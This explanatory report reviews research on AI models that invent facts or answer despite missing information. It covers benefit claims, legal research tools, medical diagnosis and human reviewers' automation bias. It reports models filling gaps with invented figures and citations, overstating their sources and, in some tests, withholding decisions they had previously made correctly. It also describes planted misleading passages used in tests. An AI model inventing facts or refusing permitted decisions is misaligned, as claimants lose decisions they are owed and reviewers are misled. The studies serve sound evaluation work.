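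Afane and colleagues conclude that stronger prompts over-correct, but their results vary by model. GPT-5.2 began to withhold decisions in cases it had previously decided correctly, whereas Gemini 3 lost only 2 points on complete cases and Sonnet 4.5 gained 6. As in ClinDet-Bench, then, better recognition of incomplete cases didn't always mean worse decisions on complete ones. The trade-off was clearer when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 more elaborate reasoning methods, such as exploring several lines of reasoning or staging a debate between copies of the model. With these methods and explicit instructions to look for gaps, GPT-5.2 recognised 84 to 96 percent of incomplete cases but decided only 50 to 74 percent of complete ones correctly.

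### SPEC, an evidence checklist

The method that Afane and colleagues propose instead is called SPEC, for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It splits the work into steps and makes no determination until the earlier steps have found the evidence sufficient. If R is the set of legal requirements and F the facts in the file, the gap is

G = {*r* in R : F does not satisfy *r*},

and the system decides only when no critical requirement is left in G.

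One of the paper's examples shows what each step has to do. A worker quit on May 15, within a week of the employer cutting their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer called the cut permanent and blamed budget constraints. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. A worker who quits over a pay cut can qualify for benefits if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected and did not accept the new terms.

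The first step retrieves the relevant passages from the statutes and the guide word for word, without drawing conclusions. Under the guide, adjudicators reviewing a pay cut should consider economic conditions, the employer's finances, whether the employer singled out one worker or cut everyone's pay in that job, and whether similar workers accepted the cut. A planning model then writes case-specific instructions for the later steps.

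Next, a model turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, considerations and case law. It isn't allowed to assess anything yet. For the pay cut, the checklist would have two requirements, unreasonableness and objection, with the guide's considerations under unreasonableness.

A second model compares the list with the file. It marks an item as satisfied only if it can quote a supporting passage, and otherwise as unaddressed. It treats stated facts as true unless another statement contradicts them, but it may not treat missing information as a "no". The file gives the size of the cut and the local pay range, but doesn't mention whether other workers received the same cut or accepted it, or whether this worker objected before leaving. For each unaddressed item, the model judges whether the missing fact could change the outcome.

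A third model reviews both earlier steps and can overrule them. Here it must decide whether quitting within a week counts as an objection. Even if it does, the guide's considerations about other workers remain unresolved. Under SPEC's rules, a gap exists when the file lacks a factor the law requires adjudicators to consider, so the result should be "inconclusive", with a request to ask the employer who else had their pay cut and the worker what they said about the cut. If the file had contained those answers, a last step would have produced a determination.

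Running on Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89 percent of complete cases and 89 percent of incomplete ones. The same model with the stronger prompt was right on 64 percent overall. Separating the steps seems to matter, since merging all three models into one lowered accuracy on incomplete cases to 75 percent. Merging only the second and third lowered it to 70 percent, though the difference between those two results is about seven cases.

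Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would be larger in practice. That holds against Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. But if 87 percent of claims were incomplete, GPT-5.2 with the stronger prompt would score about 87 percent, only 2 points behind SPEC, and so would a system that answered "inconclusive" to every claim. SPEC's remaining advantages are that it can settle most of the complete claims and tell staff what to ask for, though they may not act on this advice.

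SPEC still misses gaps, and it decided about 15 of the 139 incomplete cases when it should have waited. Every step relies on a language model, so the first can leave a requirement off the checklist, and then nothing prompts the second to look for the relevant fact. The same happens if the guide is incomplete. In Ms Lind's case, a checklist with a line for each month's pay would show that the October slip was missing, but no checklist would include the farm-work rule unless somebody had added the council's minutes to the documents.

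The study also covers only one area of law in one state. It created gaps by removing facts outright, whereas real files contain vague statements and facts whose relevance the parties dispute. SPEC costs more to run than a single prompt, and its results depend on the underlying model. It was more cautious with GPT-5.2 and more likely to decide with Gemini 3.

### Asking as a third option

A model that can only decide or abstain can't distinguish a case that one more question would settle from a case that needs a professional. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three recent models on medical diagnosis and let them decide, ask a question or defer to a professional. They showed the models 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each of 50 synthetic patient records, which made 200 situations. The models weren't told how much was missing. If a model asked, it picked one question from a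 list, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to decide or defer.

| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two models made different choices in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings, since GPT-5.6 Terra ran with reasoning switched off. Qwen still asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had the whole record.

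Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, decide or abstain. Adding the option to ask lowered its wrong decisions from 16 to 15 percent of all situations, a difference that could be chance, and its correct decisions from 52.5 to 39 percent. Of its 32 original errors, 14 became a correct diagnosis or a referral, but it also lost 43 of its 105 correct decisions. It made 30 wrong decisions with the option to ask, and at least 12 of these must have been in situations where it had previously been right or had abstained.

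Qwen's questions didn't help much either. It made a diagnosis 68 percent of the time after an answer to a question it had chosen, compared with 57 percent after an answer to a question picked at random. Those diagnoses were right 65 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. More information seems to have made the model more likely to make a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate, although with 105 pairs even the difference in how often it made one is uncertain.

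The study has no record of which cases a doctor would have decided, investigated or handed over, so it can't show that any particular deferral was wrong. Allowing only one question is also a severe limit in medicine. Ms Lind's case is simpler because one document would settle it, but the option to ask wouldn't help her if the model had already filled in the missing October data and chosen to decide.

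### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Developers can also try to build abstention into the model. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward *r* for "I don't know". Answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so a model that maximises its reward should answer only when

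*p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

A reward of 0.3 corresponds to a threshold of 65 percent. At that setting, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, its correct answers fell from 67.5 to 48 percent, and it replied "I don't know" to 41 percent of the questions. Compared with an untrained model that could also say "I don't know", the trained model lost about one correct answer for every wrong answer it avoided. That trade is well worth making if an error does 50 times as much harm as a deferral.

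The 98 percent threshold from the cost rule would need a reward of 0.96, and the results suggest that training might collapse at a much lower reward. The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on 7 percent of questions at a reward of −0.25, on 78 percent at 0 and on every question at 0.3. On open-ended mathematics problems, however, it almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce, and it never abstained afterward. When it was shown examples of abstention first, it abstained on 39 percent of the problems but gave fewer correct answers. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

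Zhang and colleagues compared training models to abstain with applying a confidence threshold from outside, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. They trained one version of each model with TruthRL, a method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They trained another version only for accuracy, then used a probe to identify its least confident answers and withheld enough of them that both versions answered the same share of questions, 56 percent on average. Of the answers given, 26.9 percent were wrong with TruthRL and 26.0 percent with the outside threshold.

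Much of TruthRL's benefit came from better answers. A good outside score was about as accurate as TruthRL at picking which answers to withhold. The outside threshold is also easier to adjust, because changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and training again moved coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. An office that wants different thresholds for refusing and paying is therefore better off with an outside score whose threshold it can set itself, if its supplier gives access to one. Neither approach came close to 98 percent accuracy in these tests. About one answer in four was still wrong after the models had declined almost half of the questions.

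Both studies trained models on answerable questions with no missing information, so a model could earn its reward by learning which subjects it knew poorly. The training gave it no practice at noticing missing information, such as an October pay slip absent from a file.

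## Supplying the missing facts from documents

A model that never learned the farm-work rule can still apply it if somebody gives it the council's minutes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this step. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to answering with the book open instead of closed.

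### From a question to a cited answer

Before a search can help a caseworker find out whether Ms Lind's apple-picking money counts as income, somebody has to load the council's documents into the collection, where a program usually cuts them into short passages. No later step can find the rule if nobody loaded the minutes that contain it. The search will also return outdated text as readily as current text if the collection still holds a version that the council has replaced.

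The search itself can compare words. But "apple-picking money" has no word in common with "seasonal agricultural earnings", so many systems also compare meanings. A program turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. A common measure of the similarity between a question *q* and a passage *d* is

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|),

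which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The system might average this with a keyword score and pass the top five passages to the model.

The text most similar to a question isn't always the text needed to answer it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. They asked another tool whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but the tool retrieved documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have identified the legal issue before searching. In Ms Lind's case, passages about the general rule on earnings could fill the top five places, and the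 model would never receive the local exception.

Next, the model writes an answer from the passages, and it can misread them. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited only described what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced.

Errors can also occur at the last step, the citation. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. A tool can also omit a citation the reader needs. Westlaw's tool several times stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law.

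### Commercial legal tools in 2024

Companies were selling retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucination at the time, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims on 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. They graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citations for its key claims. The lower half of the table gives the likely causes of the hallucinated answers, and an answer could have more than one cause.

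| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes:* poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. The two tools look equally safe in the third row only because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete answer.

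The tools' errors had different causes, which matters to a buyer. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a better search engine would have fixed only some of its errors. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which excerpts reached the model, so they partly inferred the causes. They also deliberately chose hard questions, so the error rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary use.

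These figures are now out of date, as is some of the advertising. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes vendors moving from promising no hallucinations to using the slogan "trust but verify".

### When the documents cover part of the question

A search often returns text that answers only part of a question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the supplied text was enough to answer them, and found that models often answered when it wasn't. It used only two labels, sufficient and insufficient, so text that covered half of a question counted as insufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot that grades each part of a question separately.

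Mohammadi wrote five scenarios about UK immigration, studying abroad and software for job applications. In each, a user asks a three-part question, such as whether a migrant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered. The model receives one of six versions of a reference text. Three versions cover a single part, and the other three cover the first two parts, the first and third, and all three. The resulting 30 cases contain 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

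The incomplete texts were meant to encourage a wrong conclusion. When the middle part of the health question is missing, the text still establishes that the migrant pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the visa holder, but it omits what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude, without support from the text, that care is free for the whole family.

Mohammadi ran each case five times on two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The basic prompt only called the model an advisory assistant and supplied the text. The other version added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the judge model, with these results:

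| | Haiku, basic | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, basic | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts answered anyway | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Both models could decline to answer, but mostly didn't until Mohammadi told them to. Adding this instruction may be the easiest improvement for an office that already uses retrieval. However, it also led Llama to leave some questions unanswered that the text did answer.

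Most of the remaining errors were what Mohammadi calls strengthening, where the answer is more definite than the source. Given the text "many job sites prohibit bots", a model answered "No". A model given a statement that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 concluded that the required score was 6.5. An applicant with a 6.0 might then not apply to a programme that would have accepted that score. Strengthening is hard to catch because the source does discuss the point, so a reader who glances at it may think it confirms the answer. In the *HalluHard* tests, larger models also went beyond their sources.

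The measured rate of strengthening depends on the judge. When Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same responses, it found unsupported additions in 17 percent of Haiku's covered parts and 19 percent of Llama's, even with the instruction. The drop in gap-filling depended much less on the judge. With Sonnet as the judge, gap-filling still fell from 85 to 2 percent for Haiku and from 93 to 9 percent for Llama.

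Changing the judge also removed any detectable difference between the two models under the basic prompt. The first judge found that Haiku handled 54 percent of all parts properly and Llama 44 percent, while the second put them at 30 and 32 percent. With the instruction, Haiku stayed ahead under both judges, by 12 points and then by 9. Mohammadi thinks the Haiku judge was mostly lenient, though it may also have favoured its own answers. An office that compares two products using a single judge model could end up choosing between them because of that judge's biases.

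Human grading was inconclusive. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22. Most disagreements were about added claims, and on rereading he decided that some of his own labels had been too strict.

The pilot has limits. One person wrote the cases, reference texts and grading rules, and did the hand labelling. Both judges come from Anthropic. With the instruction, Haiku made so few errors that the test probably couldn't distinguish between stronger models. The pilot does show that one instruction had a large effect on two small models, and it identifies an error that a single grade per question would miss.

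### When the documents are wrong

An instruction to stay within the documents gives no protection if a document is false or out of date. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models, using 1,000 questions from two standard sets. The same question came with passages that answered it, with related passages that didn't, or with one passage that Setiawan had altered to support a wrong answer, placed among four irrelevant ones. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", a passage about Tami Lynn now named Anne Archer. (Only 532 of the questions allowed a clean alteration.)

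Setiawan told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1 percent of the time. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6 percent of the time on average, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted name or figure. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8 percent.

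This reflects a limit of the instruction more than a failure to follow it, because the altered passage does contain enough information to answer. The models also usually had no reason to doubt the passage, since they got only 12 percent of these questions right without any passages. The 41.6 percent figure doesn't show that they detected the other altered passages. Setiawan didn't test one genuine passage among four irrelevant ones, and the models might have abstained on many of those too.

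Setiawan also tried comparing the model's answer from the passages with its answer from memory, and abstaining if the two conflicted. This reduced answers based on altered passages to 13.3 percent, but it also withheld half of the answers the models had got right when the passages were good.

For a benefits office, that check could do more harm than good. The council supplies its minutes because the farm-work rule is missing from the model's training data. If training has left the model strongly favoring the answer that all earnings count, the correct document will conflict with that answer and the check will block the right one. An outdated rule would probably pass, because the training data is likely to contain the same version. The council is better off making a named person responsible for the collection, including dating every rule and removing replaced versions.

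### Legal tools in 2026

Today's legal AI systems are far more capable than those of 2024, and some tests now penalise hallucination directly. One is Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, based on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. An AI agent reads the documents in a case and produces legal work, such as a memo or a deposition summary. Three judge models grade the work against a list of criteria, typically about 55, and each gives credit only if the work meets all of them. A task scores zero if the work contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis added this penalty after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred.

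According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the check flags statements that contradict the case documents, content attributed to the documents that they don't contain, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in the record. An invented figure for Ms Lind's October pay would be an error of the third kind. The check ignores citations to statutes and case law, so it measures faithfulness to the file rather than knowledge of the law.

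| System | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Astra for Law, which has the highest score, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 for legal research that went on sale in September, according to *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026). It averaged 0.03 hallucinations per task, or about four in the whole test, so its score is low mostly because it missed criteria. If it had a 94.4 percent chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only 4 percent of the time. Its actual score is higher because the misses cluster in some tasks.

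Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than Astra for Law but made over 50 times as many material errors per task. A lawyer who checked memos only for completeness would therefore prefer Muse Spark, even though it is less reliable.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs Harvey's tasks with different judges and describes no hallucination penalty. The top model in November, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 percent of the criteria but fully completed only 27.1 percent of the tasks. The set-up differs too much from Harvey's for a comparison of the results to show how much the penalty lowers scores.

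Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) more closely measures how well systems find the law itself. In November the best system, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully passed 55.8 percent of the benchmark's tasks on US law. The other 44 percent aren't all hallucinations, since an answer also fails if it leaves something out. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a set of case-law problems that leading models couldn't solve in March, even with web search. Harvey selected these problems because the models failed them, so the set doesn't show how common such problems were.

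None of these tests repeats the 2024 questions on the current products of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. An earlier study by Vals AI put 200 research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, but it did not include the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Thomson Reuters runs its own tests, and *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed its CoCounsel assistant on 50 complex tasks. A law firm choosing among these products would do well to try them on questions from its own files whose answers it already knows.

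### Which gap retrieval closes

Retrieval can often supply facts the model lacks. Once the search finds the minutes, the model can apply the farm-work rule, and a caseworker can open the passage and check it.

Supplying documents usually can't close a case gap. No search of the council's documents will find Ms Lind's October slip, because nobody has sent it in. A search for her October pay will return her August and September slips, which are the most similar text available and make averaging the two look reasonable. Supplying the law doesn't prevent this either, since the systems in the Colorado study had it and still often decided too early.

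Retrieval can fetch the October figure too if the council is legally allowed to search the hospital's payroll records and those records are detailed enough. Michigan's quarterly wage totals, for example, were not detailed enough.

Mohammadi's results suggest that, as a modest precaution in other cases, the council could ask the model to list each month's hospital pay separately, with a source for each, and to report any month the file doesn't cover. October then becomes an uncovered part of a three-part question, which is where the instruction worked best, though nobody has tested it on benefit claims. If the council asks only whether she qualifies, the model could cite the minutes correctly for the farm-work rule and still count $1,330 for October without any document to support it.

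## What human reviewers catch and miss

Suppose the model does that, and a caseworker has to approve the result before the council writes to Ms Lind. The screen shows an average income of $1,330, a correct citation of the minutes and a recommendation to pay. This check works only if the caseworker notices that one of the three monthly figures has no slip to support it.

People often accept a machine's suggestion when they should have questioned it. Researchers first noticed this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. A caseworker with forty files to approve will give less attention to a program that is usually right.

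Invented content is harder to spot than an ordinary mistake. A typing error that turned October's pay into $13,300 would stand out from the other two months, but the $1,330 the model invented is close to them and is what a reviewer expects to see. The caseworker can find the error only by opening the file and checking for October's pay slip, which is missing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more as its answers get harder to check. Fluent prose may add to the effect, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

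### Caseworkers with good and bad advice

The trial closest to Ms Lind's situation took place in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US program that helps poor households buy food. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45. They asked everyone not to look anything up.

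| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but individual wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. On easy questions, caseworkers were right 75 percent of the time without a chatbot and 30 percent of the time with a wrong suggestion. On hard ones, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 22 to 13 percent, since there was less to lose. (The comparison covers 35 questions, only four of them easy, so the 30 percent is a rough figure.)

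The caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. They also rejected good advice. Caseworkers who saw the best chatbots' suggestions would have scored at least 96 percent by copying them, but they scored 20 points lower. An office that adds a reviewer to catch the model's errors therefore also gets some of the reviewer's errors.

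These caseworkers had no documents to check against, and 37 percent of them failed a question that tested whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept this group in the analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Excluding the group gave similar results.

### Training, warnings and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked under better conditions. They had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

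The doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three error-free recommendations helped both groups equally, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced automation bias, though the course clearly didn't eliminate it.

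A warning on the screen did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

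That is encouraging, but a traffic-light warning like this can only flag errors that other models detect, and all three models might lack the farm-work rule.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias at the higher of two training levels, but its sample was only 20 residents.

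The radiologists' experience may have helped more than the caseworkers' because it was experience of the task itself. An expert can read a mammogram without help, but a caseworker who deals with a dozen benefit programs can work for years without encountering the rule in question.

Some agreement with a wrong model is coincidence, because people and models find the same cases hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by running an assistant in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors handled 260 simulated consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't see the assistant and 55.8 percent if they could. The 17-point difference could be due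 to chance in a study this small. With the assistant, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent without it, and consultations took about a tenth longer.

### When the source seems to agree

Citations should make review easier, since the reviewer can compare the answer with the cited text. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system built on an open model, with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

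Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. (Part of the gain may come from thinking about the question twice, because no group did so without CORA.)

In 48 decisions, the physician had started out right and CORA was wrong, so deferring to CORA would have introduced an error. Physicians kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

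Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof of a claim it doesn't establish. In the *HalluHard* tests, web search removed most invented sources but left many errors of this kind.

### Reviewers who could see for themselves

Human review worked well in a randomised trial of lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without PulmoFoundation, a model that analyses tissue images. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did worse by adopting its error.

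PulmoFoundation isn't a language model, and it made few errors that could have misled the pathologists. But they could also check its answers against the tissue. The Los Angeles caseworkers had no comparable way to check, though a caseworker with Ms Lind's pay slips would.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the assessment wholesale. The trial didn't test how doctors would respond to a wrong assessment.

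### Fabricated cases in court

Courts provide the best real-world record of what reviewers miss, because opponents and judges read a lawyer's citations after the lawyer has approved them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects court decisions about invented material in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and had 2,334 by 23 November, the latter figure according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

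Charlotin's database includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, plus some in which AI use remained an allegation. It counts court decisions rather than penalties, since some courts only issued a warning, and it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because the total number of filings prepared with AI is unknown.

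Most entries also do not show a professional reviewer failing. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries on 12 October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

New cases seem to be declining. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models. But the latest counts will probably rise, because some cases are added to the database after the quarter they belong to. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and only 117 are recorded for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions belonged to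 earlier periods.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and a much larger search supports his view. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid case citations. One reason they give is that people often made citation errors before chatbots existed. An invalid citation may be a typing error, which makes fabrications harder to identify.

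*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist. It conservatively estimates 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Invented citations are the easiest fabrications to catch, since anyone can search for a case or an article by name. Reviewers can't check a claimant's wages this way, because no public index lists what a hospital paid a cook in October. If reviewers miss invented citations, an office shouldn't assume that they catch invented facts about a claimant.

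### Consultants' reports

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and attributed words to a Federal Court judgment that didn't contain them. The report had passed through both Deloitte and the department before publication.

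Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Emails released by DEWR include an enquiry from a journalist whom a welfare academic had contacted about "a significant number of errors". The enquiry begins with works attributed to the scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, including a book about Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency. A second enquiry to DEWR, on 27 August, questioned the court cases in the report. An expert in a small field knows most of its books, so they notice an unfamiliar title that a general reader wouldn't.

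The corrected version of DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes, and describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a Greens party press release about a Senate hearing. The Finance Department told the hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media.

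Hale (2026) reports in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a KPMG publication about AI was full of hallucinations. Hale also relays a warning from GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, that invented citations are becoming more common.

### When review pays

A council can estimate what it gains per claim by having a model draft decisions and a caseworker check them:

net benefit = S − K − *e* × *m* × H.

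S is the value of the time the draft saves, K is the cost of checking it, *e* is the model's error rate, *m* is the share of the model's errors that the caseworker misses, and H is the harm from each missed error.

In an invented example, a draft saves $100 worth of time and a wrong decision does $10,000 worth of harm. The model is wrong on 2 percent of claims. A half-hour check costs $25 and misses a quarter of the errors. The net benefit is 100 − 25 − 0.02 × 0.25 × 10,000, or $25 per claim. The council then buys a model that makes half as many errors.

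| Model and check | Errors missed | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | Net benefit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, half-hour check | 25% | 5 | $25 |
| New model, half-hour check | 25% | 2.5 | $50 |
| New model, six-minute check | 80% | 8 | $15 |
| New model, no check | 100% | 10 | $0 |

With the old model, a careful caseworker found an error in about one claim in 67. With the new model, the caseworker finds an error in about one claim in 133 and can go weeks without finding any. If caseworkers respond by cutting each check to six minutes ($5), and so miss 80 percent of errors, the better model leads to more wrong decisions than the old one did. The council may not notice, because it saves $20 a claim on checking and the harm falls on people like Ms Lind.

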